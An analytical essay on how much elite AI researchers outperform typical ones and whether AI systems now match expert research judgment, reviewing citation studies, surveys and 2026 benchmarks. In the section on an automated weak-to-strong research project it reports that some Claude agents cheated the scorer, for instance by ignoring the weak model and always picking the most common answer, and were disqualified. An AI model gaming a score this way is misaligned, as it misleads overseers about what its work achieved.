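In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had written. He found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one, a pattern now called Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with a single paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. About 60% of all authors had just one. But many people who publish once soon leave research, so Lotka's law exaggerates the differences among those who make a career of it, who are the people frontier laboratories choose from.

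*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) tested whether the pattern holds more widely. It used 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and measured performance by counts of papers in leading journals, award nominations, election wins and the like. A heavy-tailed Pareto distribution fitted better than a normal one in about 94% of the samples.

Critics argued that the long tails came from how performance was measured. In 2014, James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett wrote that counting rare successes produces a long tail almost automatically, because most people score zero or one and nobody can score below zero. Aguinis later moderated the claim. In 2017, he, Harry Joo and Kyle Bradley compared more kinds of distribution in 229 samples and found that about 75% of the samples best fitted a distribution whose tail thins out faster than a Pareto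 tail. Output in those samples is still very unequal, but extreme stars are less common than a Pareto distribution would predict.

None of these counts separates ability from luck. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to do this in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), using the careers of 2,887 physicists, along with scientists in other fields. They found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last. Scientists often have their biggest success when they are young mainly because they publish more then.

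Sinatra and colleagues built a model on this finding, in which a paper's impact is *Q* × *p*. *Q* is specific to the scientist and stays about the same throughout a career, while *p* is the luck of the particular paper. Scientists differ in *Q*, so some are more likely to write an important paper, but a single hit is weak evidence of a high *Q*. Suppose 100 researchers with the same *Q* each write one paper, and one of the papers happens to have ten times the usual impact. A firm that pays that paper's author ten times the usual salary should expect the author's next paper to have the usual impact.

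Sinatra and colleagues calculated *Q* from citations, so it reflects any lasting advantage in colleagues, equipment or reputation as well as ability. Recognised scientists tend to attract more recognition, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect in 1968. It is a form of cumulative advantage, in which early success brings resources that lead to more success.

Early success can greatly increase the resources a researcher gets later. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch scientists whose grant applications had scored just above or just below the cut-off. Despite almost identical scores, those just above it accumulated more than twice as much funding over the next eight years. An AI laboratory could allocate compute the same way. Someone whose first big experiment succeeds would get more chips,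 run more experiments and look better still.

Reputation alone seems to matter less. Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang (2014) found in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* that after scientists received a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, citations to their earlier papers rose only slightly and briefly. So fame probably explains only a small part of the gap in citations. It could still explain much of the gap in credit within a team, since outsiders tend to remember only the best-known name.

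### What happened when eminent scientists died

A better way to measure how much a researcher matters is to see what happens after they are gone. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examined the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by an average of 5% to 8% compared with that of similar scientists who hadn't lost a star collaborator, and it did not recover.

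Unexpected deaths of star scientists provide stronger causal evidence of how much stars contribute than citation counts do. A star's citations also reflect collaborators' work and the resources that came with success. Simply comparing the star's collaborators with other scientists wouldn't help much, because eminent people can choose strong collaborators. But the timing of an unexpected death is unrelated to how the collaborators' research is going. If their output then falls behind that of a similar group, the loss of the star is the likely cause.

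The fall was related more to shared research topics than to working in the same place, which suggests that collaborators mainly lost a source of ideas rather than a nearby colleague's help. If a star has 40 collaborators (an invented number) and each becomes 6% less productive, the total loss equals the output of 2.4 of those collaborators, in addition to the loss of the star's own papers.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay and Graff Zivin, with Christian Fons-Rosen, then studied how the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists affected their whole fields. After a star died, collaborators published less in the star's field, but outsiders who had never worked with the star published roughly 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the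 field's leaders while the star was alive.

An eminent scientist can make close colleagues more productive and still hold back other approaches. The same could happen in an AI laboratory if a star's favourite project takes compute away from other people's ideas. If the star leaves, progress might slow in the star's area and speed up in another. That would make the star decisive for what the laboratory works on, but not necessarily for how fast it progresses.

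Losing a colleague who isn't a star can also reduce researchers' output. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records to study the early deaths of ordinary inventors. Eight years later, their co-inventors had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they would otherwise have had. The different measures make this hard to compare with the 5% to 8% for stars, but it suggests that much of the loss when a colleague dies is the loss of a working relationship. A firm that hires one famous person away from their team may not gain the benefit of those relationships.

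Resignations from AI laboratories can't replace deaths as evidence of researchers' contributions, because researchers often leave when things are going badly. Meta was losing researchers around the time of Llama 4's lukewarm reception. Those departures would have coincided with disappointing results even if they had no effect.

### The survey behind the 3.7 figure

The most widely used figure for AI researchers comes from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasting model includes how much better the best researchers are at choosing experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines this as "the ratio of top to median researchers' value per selected experiment" and estimates it at 3.7, drawing on a survey of 12 people.

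"Top" means the 99.9th percentile, or the best researcher in a thousand, and the median researcher is in the middle of the same group. If both choose experiments of the same size, each of the top researcher's choices gives a laboratory 3.7 times as much progress as each of the median researcher's. The figure leaves out programming speed and management. It also doesn't mean that a laboratory with the top researcher progresses 3.7 times as fast as one without.

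This figure comes from respondents' impressions, not from measurements of experiments, and 12 answers are too few to give a reliable average even of impressions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* warns that only some of the model's values are grounded in data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

An earlier survey by the same group asked a broader question. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, compared with the 4 times that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed beforehand. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. If the effects multiply, other skills, such as implementing the experiments, account for the remaining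 factor of about 1.9.

This question is about replacing everybody, so the answer can't be the value of hiring one person. Kokotajlo and Lifland also noted that a real company already has some excellent people, and they assumed that raising its actual staff to the level of the best would speed up research only 2.5 times.

The respondents in the earlier survey knew frontier laboratories from the inside, so their answers deserve some weight. But people in a company that celebrates star researchers may overestimate how much those researchers contribute. The two figures for choosing experiments, 3.25 and 3.7, are close, but this agreement is little extra evidence because they come from the same forecasting group and at most 20 answers.

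### Human experts on the same tasks

Direct tests avoid this problem by giving several people the same task. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR recorded 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven AI research tasks, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster. Participants started with a working solution, which scored 0, and METR's own strong solution scored 1.

Experts failed to improve on the starting solution in 18% of attempts and matched or beat METR's solution in 24%. All the participants were qualified for this kind of work, so even experts can get very different results over a single day.

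These results can't be turned into a ratio like 3.7, because some people scored 0 and a score can't be divided by 0. The 61 people made only 71 attempts, so at most 10 of them tried more than one task. The results therefore also don't show whether a person who scored 0 was a weak researcher, had a bad day or got an unsuitable task. If everyone had attempted all seven tasks and the same people had kept scoring highest, that would be evidence of ability.

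Epoch AI adds that the tasks are small and isolated. Work at a frontier laboratory can involve millions of lines of code, vague goals and coordination between many people. The gap might be wider there, because bad choices have longer to do damage, or narrower, because colleagues catch mistakes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer benchmark, has a similar limitation for this purpose because its human baseline is only the best of at least two attempts at each task.

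### Where algorithmic progress came from

The history of AI offers a different kind of evidence. Individual researchers could have mattered enormously if progress came from a few big ideas, but not if it came from thousands of small improvements.

Earlier research had estimated that, because of better algorithms, training a language model to a given level of performance took about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They replaced modern components of small models with older ones and measured how much more compute the models then needed in training to perform equally well.

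Most of the changes made little difference, and few saved more than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped. The modern model needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times less.

Gundlach and colleagues then made the models larger and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of compute. They extrapolated this trend to the amounts developers used in 2023. The other innovation whose value changed with scale was a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI researchers published a recommendation for this division in 2020, which DeepMind researchers corrected in 2022.

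| Change | Estimated saving in compute by 2023 | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 11.7 |

The Transformer therefore accounts for about 72% of the doublings, and the two largest changes together for 88%. This very unequal distribution seems to conflict with Anthropic's view that most progress is incremental, though Anthropic agrees that ideas like the Transformer are rare and important.

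The 72% depends heavily on the extrapolation, because the largest Transformers tested had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while frontier models have many billions. The total is about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. If 22,000 is right, the Transformer's share falls to about 59%. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data or study the advances in reinforcement learning since 2023, on which many of today's elite researchers built their reputations.

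Their results also show that measured yearly progress depends on the baseline model. Transformers appear to become more efficient every year when compared with the LSTM, because developers keep using more compute, but the same series of models can show no growth in efficiency when compared with an earlier Transformer. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas therefore comes from the Transformer, introduced in 2017, and increased spending on compute.

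Research taste might still matter a lot for finding the next such idea. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one, and was 77 times with the compute typical of notable models in 2017. Another idea might look worse than existing methods in a small experiment and overtake them only in a big one. A researcher who could recognise such an idea early would be extremely valuable. But a laboratory with enough compute could also find it by running larger tests, without relying on exceptional intuition.

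### Simultaneous discovery and fast imitation

A big idea makes its inventor indispensable only if nobody else would soon have had it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection.

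In AI, several people independently worked out versions of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Two groups described the variational autoencoder, a type of model that generates images and other data, within weeks of each other around the end of 2013.

The Transformer is a less clear case. Its 2017 paper has eight authors, who described their contributions as equal and listed their names in random order. They built on attention, a method that lets a model give more weight to the relevant parts of a text, which other researchers had introduced in 2014. A month before the paper appeared, a team at Facebook published a translation system with a different design that also avoided reading text one word at a time. Many people were clearly working on the problem, but nobody knows how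 long someone else would have taken to find this solution. Even a two-year delay would have changed the industry.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out discoveries made only once, so they can't show how often an idea would have stayed undiscovered for decades without one particular person.

Merton suggested a way to reconcile the importance of great scientists with simultaneous discovery. In 1961 he wrote that the physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that about 30 other scientists, between them, also made independently. Science could have managed without Kelvin on any one of these discoveries, but he did the work of many people. The same might be true of an elite researcher at an AI laboratory. Somebody else would eventually have had each of the researcher's ideas, but the laboratory would have got them sooner and from one person.

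How long a laboratory benefits from a breakthrough depends on how fast competitors catch up. Google published the Transformer, and within a year OpenAI had used it to build its first GPT model. Secrecy gives only limited protection. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid the full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well in mathematics and coding, and published its method. Moonshot AI described a similar model the same week. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, so copying may explain part of DeepSeek's progress. Either way, the people who made o1 possible gave OpenAI a lead of only months, though that could still be very valuable in a close race.

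### The best researcher against the second best

The surveys suggest that the best AI researchers are perhaps three to six times as good as the median one, mostly because they choose better experiments. None of the evidence supports a gap of 30 or 100 times in ability. Ratios in the tens come from counts of publications, where luck, resources and short careers widen the spread.

A laboratory that loses its best researcher can turn to its second best, though, rather than to the median one. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that research taste is lognormally distributed, so the 3.7 figure also implies values for the researchers between the median and the best.

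| Rank among 1,000 researchers (illustration) | Value per chosen experiment, compared with the median |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3.7 |
| 2nd | 3.4 |
| 10th | 2.7 |
| 100th | 1.7 |
| 500th | 1.0 |

The best researcher is only about 9% better than the second best. Even if the best were 10 times as good as the median researcher, instead of 3.7 times, the lead over the second best would be about 17%.

Whether this gap in ability makes the best researcher decisive or replaceable depends on how the laboratory is organised. If one person chooses all the experiments, replacing the best researcher with the second best means getting about 8% less from every experiment. On an annual research compute budget of $5 billion, that is like wasting around $400 million, enough to justify even the disputed pay packages of 2025. If all 1,000 researchers choose an equal share of the experiments, losing the best one lowers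 the average by only about 0.2%, too little to notice. The AI Futures Project's model uses the simple average, which probably understates the importance of the best people, since they often set the direction for everyone else.

All of this rests on 12 people's impressions and an assumption about the shape of the curve. A frontier laboratory could measure how unequal contributions are much better by using its own records of who proposed each experiment, how much compute the experiment used and whether the result went into a released model. No laboratory has published such an analysis.

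## Whether AI systems can match expert research judgment

A laboratory that loses an elite researcher can turn to its second-best human or, increasingly, to an AI system. How well the AI system would do depends on the kind of judgment the laboratory needs. By late 2026 AI systems had matched or beaten hired experts at choosing the next experiment on small problems that someone else had set. They were worse at predicting which proposals experts would prefer, and the evidence on whether they could have original ideas was mixed. Hardly anyone had tested how well they decide which problems matter.

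### Choosing experiments

Most tests of AI research mix judgment with programming, so a model with good ideas can fail because its code has a bug. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) separates the two. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words and interprets the result. Another AI system, the Coder, writes and runs the code. It is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether its instructions come from a person or a model. An automatic monitor sends back any instructions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions itself.

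TasteVal has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that future models can't find the answers online. They published one other task that they had not used. In it, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's error, averaged equally across the nine languages. The text includes only about 12 million tokens of Zulu, compared with 1.5 billion of Mandarin, so the Researcher must decide how much of the Zulu to use and whether to repeat it.

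Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023, with six attempts per task. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. They also hired 24 people who had relevant experience and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject first, then worked with the same Coder and the same compute. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

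The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is how many times less compute one researcher needs than another to reach the same result. If the best expert on a task reaches their final score after 40 hours and a model reaches that score after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model never reaches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's own final score. A model that takes 40 hours to reach a final score the expert passed after 8 has a multiplier of 8/40, or 0.2. Jaffe and Sherburn average the results with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

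Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and converted the results into multiples of the human baseline. They did this because a direct comparison with the expert can't show how far a model exceeds the expert's best score.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score, with the best expert attempt as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
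| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

With a multiplier of 2.3, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The multiplier's interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. An average run cost $282, including the chip and the Coder, which is about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert.

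Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. The leading models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and has doubled every three months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

These two trends are compatible because researchers tend to improve their results quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score in 17 hours and needs another 23 hours for the last 10%. A model that reaches the expert's final score in 17 hours has a multiplier of about 2.3, but its score is only 11% higher than the expert's was at 17 hours. Near the expert's level, a small lead in score can therefore mean a large lead in compute, which may explain part of the acceleration. The multiplier matters most to a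 laboratory that wants to reach a known standard sooner, but a laboratory that wants a result nobody has achieved has more reason to look at the final score, where Opus 5.5 leads by only 14%.

### What TasteVal leaves out

TasteVal's tasks come with a fast and accurate score, whereas frontier researchers often have to work out how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts didn't try this harder version, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

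People kept one advantage. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Mistaking a chance improvement for a real one could be very expensive on a large training run.

TasteVal also provides little evidence about invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature. Nor did any of the experts' submissions, of which 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something that beats careful tuning.

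Jaffe and Sherburn mention a "large variance" among the human experts but give no ratio between the best and the typical one, so their human results can't replace the 12-person survey behind the 3.7 figure.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. On the recent trend, research taste doubles with little more than half as much general improvement in AI as the model had assumed. With this change, the model's estimate of the chance that better taste alone would set off an accelerating cycle of improvement rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these numbers "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The numbers depend on the assumptions that the trend continues, that it applies to research with far more chips, and that the untested parts of research taste improve equally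 fast. TasteVal is also not fully independent of the forecast, because Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project helped design it.

### Choosing the next step in real work

Anthropic tested a smaller decision under more realistic conditions. It searched its own researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 for moments when a person had taken a detour, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person's or the model's next step was better.

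Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the person in 51% of 129 such moments. Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, did so in 64%. But Anthropic had picked moments when the person was known to have chosen badly, so 64% doesn't mean that the model had better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic reports in a footnote that for 127 other moments, when the person's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

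These two results allow a rough estimate of how often researchers would have to go astray for the model to be better overall. If a share *d* of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, the model wins 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) of the time, which exceeds one half only if *d* is above about 68%. Good researchers presumably don't go astray that often, so in April 2026 they probably still chose better next steps than the model in most cases. The model could already be useful as a second opinion if someone could tell when its advice was better.

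Claude judged Claude's suggestions, which is a weakness because a judge may favour suggestions that resemble its own. The 20% result makes extreme favouritism unlikely. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the moments and the judging method stayed the same.

### A research project run by agents

A stronger claim for AI judgment comes from a project in which agents made a long series of such choices. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how a weak model can teach a stronger one without holding it back. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70% using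 only the weak model's teaching closes half the gap.

Two researchers on the project spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. They proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

The comparison favoured the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked about 112. The people were adjusting known methods, and nothing suggests that they were the best researchers available for this problem. The agents could also submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring. Some of them cheated, for instance by ignoring the weak model and always choosing the most common answer to a maths problem. Wen and colleagues detected and disqualified these entries.

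The agents' methods didn't always work on other tasks or models. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one closed 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, they found no statistically significant improvement. They suspect they applied it badly, but they also think the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. That is a failure of judgment if the aim is a method others can use.

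Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of taste by testing many ideas, because with enough cheap experiments they may eventually find what a researcher with good taste would have tried first. Each training run in this project took less than two hours, so testing a bad idea took little time. A laboratory can't test ideas this freely when each experiment costs tens of millions of yuan. The agents' success is therefore evidence mainly about small, measurable problems, and a follow-up project addressed the same kind of problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, that public benchmarks already measure.

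### Ranking proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge which AI safety proposals deserve compute before any experiment runs. They used Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred.

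Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Every other model scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing, including Opus 5, which was roughly level with the best experts in TasteVal. These scores date from August 2026 and don't include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

One explanation is that TasteVal lets a model learn from its experiments, while TASTE requires it to judge proposals before there are any results. Baig and colleagues also found simpler faults. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the instructions warned against this. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question,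 hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points. Engineers may be able to correct faults like these fairly quickly, without giving the models any deeper understanding of research.

Before discussion, the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only judgments made with strong confidence after discussion, and rose further when they also required the scores to differ by at least two points. Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal (17%) or didn't know about earlier work (9%). In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

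Low agreement between experts limits what any test of this kind can show. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 77% implies that *p* is about 87%. A perfect judge would match the experts' preferences only about 87% of the time, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. If Baig and colleagues had used the unfiltered first impressions, with 53% agreement, a perfect judge would have scored only about 62%.

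The experts could also share a bias, such as a preference for fashionable methods. They would then agree often and still be wrong, and a model with better judgment would score lower for disagreeing with them. Nobody carried out the proposals, so there is no way to check whether the experts were right.

In a thread on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the experts had discussed their judgments and the models had not. The reply confirmed this and added that only after discussion did the experts agree more often than chance would predict. The 77% is therefore more fairly described as the performance of experts who have talked to each other and are sure of their answer. This is still a reasonable standard for AI systems to meet, because a laboratory can also let its senior people talk before they allocate compute.

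Models do much better at predicting which papers are cited more. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year, one with significantly more citations than the other. Their best model picked the more cited paper 82.7% of the time, and did equally well on papers from 2025 that were newer than its training data. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without special training. Training also helped when both papers were on similar topics, so the models had learned more than which topics were popular.

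This is an easier problem than TASTE. The abstract of a finished paper usually reports whether the idea worked, which someone choosing between proposals doesn't know. Citations reflect attention as well as quality. Tong and colleagues don't report how well human experts do on the same pairs, so an experienced researcher might score higher or lower than 82.7%.

### Having original ideas

AI systems can produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. Several studies in 2026 examined whether these ideas resemble researchers' own.

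*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, July 2026) collected 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. It gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were motivated by the need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. People more often started from an unexplained result, a risk of failure or a shortage of resources.

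The instructions may have caused some of this difference. The models received a handful of papers and had to look for gaps across them, which encourages ideas that connect the papers. The human researchers had years of other experience to draw on, including failed experiments. The models' ideas were not necessarily worse. An AI annotator rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more precise than the human ones about the obstacle to overcome. But a laboratory that relied on one model for all its ideas might keep getting the same kind of idea.

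In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how many ideas in 2026 papers the models had anticipated. The models reached only 18% of the level at which the human papers matched each other. They often identified the same problem as a human paper but rarely the same approach. For example, one paper reduced the overhead of moving parts of a model in and out of memory by retraining the component that selects them, while one AI proposal left that component unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would select.

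A model with a low match rate could still have good taste, because the best idea might be one that nobody else has had. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from human reviewers. The reviewers' ratings are therefore better evidence of taste. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents without being told which were AI proposals. Human papers averaged 49 out of 100 overall and AI proposals averaged 39. The gap was largest for the expected chance of success, where human papers averaged 71 and AI proposals 50. The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst on that measure, so they were probably weak ideas rather than good ones that humans had missed.

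However, the human documents had an advantage over untested proposals because they described research that people had already carried out and thought worth publishing. The reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so the blinding was weak. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, still beat the human papers on soundness and contribution. Zhong and colleagues tested mostly small and mid-range models, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better.

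Training can change the ideas that models propose. Tong and colleagues rewarded a model for ideas that their citation predictor rated highly. A panel of three other AI models then preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's about 80% of the time. Nobody tested the ideas in experiments, so the result may show only that the model had learned to produce ideas that AI judges prefer.

### The spanning-tree algorithm

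The best evidence that an AI system can have an important original idea comes from theoretical computer science. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had known since the 1990s of an equally fast method that relies on random choices, but they had spent decades looking for one that doesn't.

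The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They said their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify the result, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

Other algorithms papers from the same month give AI less of the credit. For *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the authors developed the main ideas in discussions with GPT-6 Astra. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning-tree paper, acknowledges help from the Astra models with some proofs and the writing. In joint work like this, even the people involved may not know who had the decisive idea.

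The spanning-tree result is an informal comparison with the best people in a field, since many leading computer scientists had failed to find such an algorithm. It is much harder to dismiss than a high score from a reviewer. But failures usually go unpublished, so the result doesn't show how often the model would solve a problem this hard.

It may also exaggerate what AI systems can do in AI research. An AI system can easily discard a thousand wrong proofs, because checking a proof needs no experiment. Ideas for training frontier models need full-scale tests, which a laboratory can rarely afford. The model's originality might carry over to AI research, but its ideas would be harder to check there.

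### Choosing problems

In all of these successes, people had chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote TasteVal's tasks, Wen and colleagues picked a safety problem with a clear score, and the spanning-tree problem was already famous. Jack Clark discussed the safety project in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He wrote that the true question was when machines could propose research directions effectively, which would remove "the only meaningful role a human played" in the work. Two months later, Anthropic wrote that Claude still had large gaps in judgment when choosing goals, though it published no measurement of them.

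There is some evidence that AI systems choose from too narrow a range of research tasks and methods. Zhong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write as many proposals about automated research as there were human papers on the subject. The human papers covered 200 kinds of task, while the model covered 36 when it could choose freely. Most of the agents in Wen and colleagues' safety project also soon settled on a few similar methods when they weren't given different starting points.

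Breadth is easy to restore, though, even without an elite researcher. When Zhong and colleagues assigned topics automatically and let the model see earlier proposals, it covered 192 kinds of task, but its ideas matched the human ones hardly any better. A laboratory would most want to know whether an AI system can recognise the few problems that will matter most in two years. A fair test would have people and AI systems choose problems now, give each problem the same staff and compute, and compare the results years later. Nobody has published such a test, and the AI systems in it would be obsolete by the time it finished.

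### How good the human competitors were

The people in these tests were mostly competent specialists. None of the tests set out to recruit elite researchers.

| Type of judgment | Evidence | Human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | Jaffe and Sherburn | Best attempt by two or more hired experts per task |
| Choosing the next step | Anthropic | Its own researchers, at moments when they had gone astray |
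| Running a project | Wen and colleagues | Two of the project's authors |
| Ranking proposals | Baig and colleagues | Ten researchers with up to four years' experience in AI safety |
| Predicting citations | Tong and colleagues | None reported |
| Having ideas | Zhong and colleagues | Authors of papers from 2026 |
| Having ideas | Spanning-tree algorithm | Everyone who had tried the problem, informally |
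| Choosing problems | No direct test | None |

By a rough calculation, the best researcher in a thousand might be about 2.8 times as good as TasteVal's human baseline. This assumes that each task had three experts, drawn at random from the kind of researchers the AI Futures Project asked about. The best of three such people stands, on average, at the 75th percentile. The calculation also assumes that research taste follows the Project's curve, on which the best researcher in a thousand is 3.7 times as good as the median and someone at the 75th percentile is about 1.3 times as good.

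By this estimate, Opus 5.5, at 2.3, is slightly behind the best human researchers, at 2.8. If compute multipliers keep doubling every three months, a newer model would catch up in about a month. If messier problems halve the models' multiplier but not the people's, it would take about four months. The estimate combines 12 people's impressions with a result from eight small tasks, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from well below 2.8 to well above it. Even so, if an elite researcher's main strength is choosing the next experiment on a well-defined problem, AI systems will probably soon do this equally well. The tests provide no comparable estimate for researchers whose strength is knowing which problem to work on.

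## Which work and decisions laboratories still leave to people

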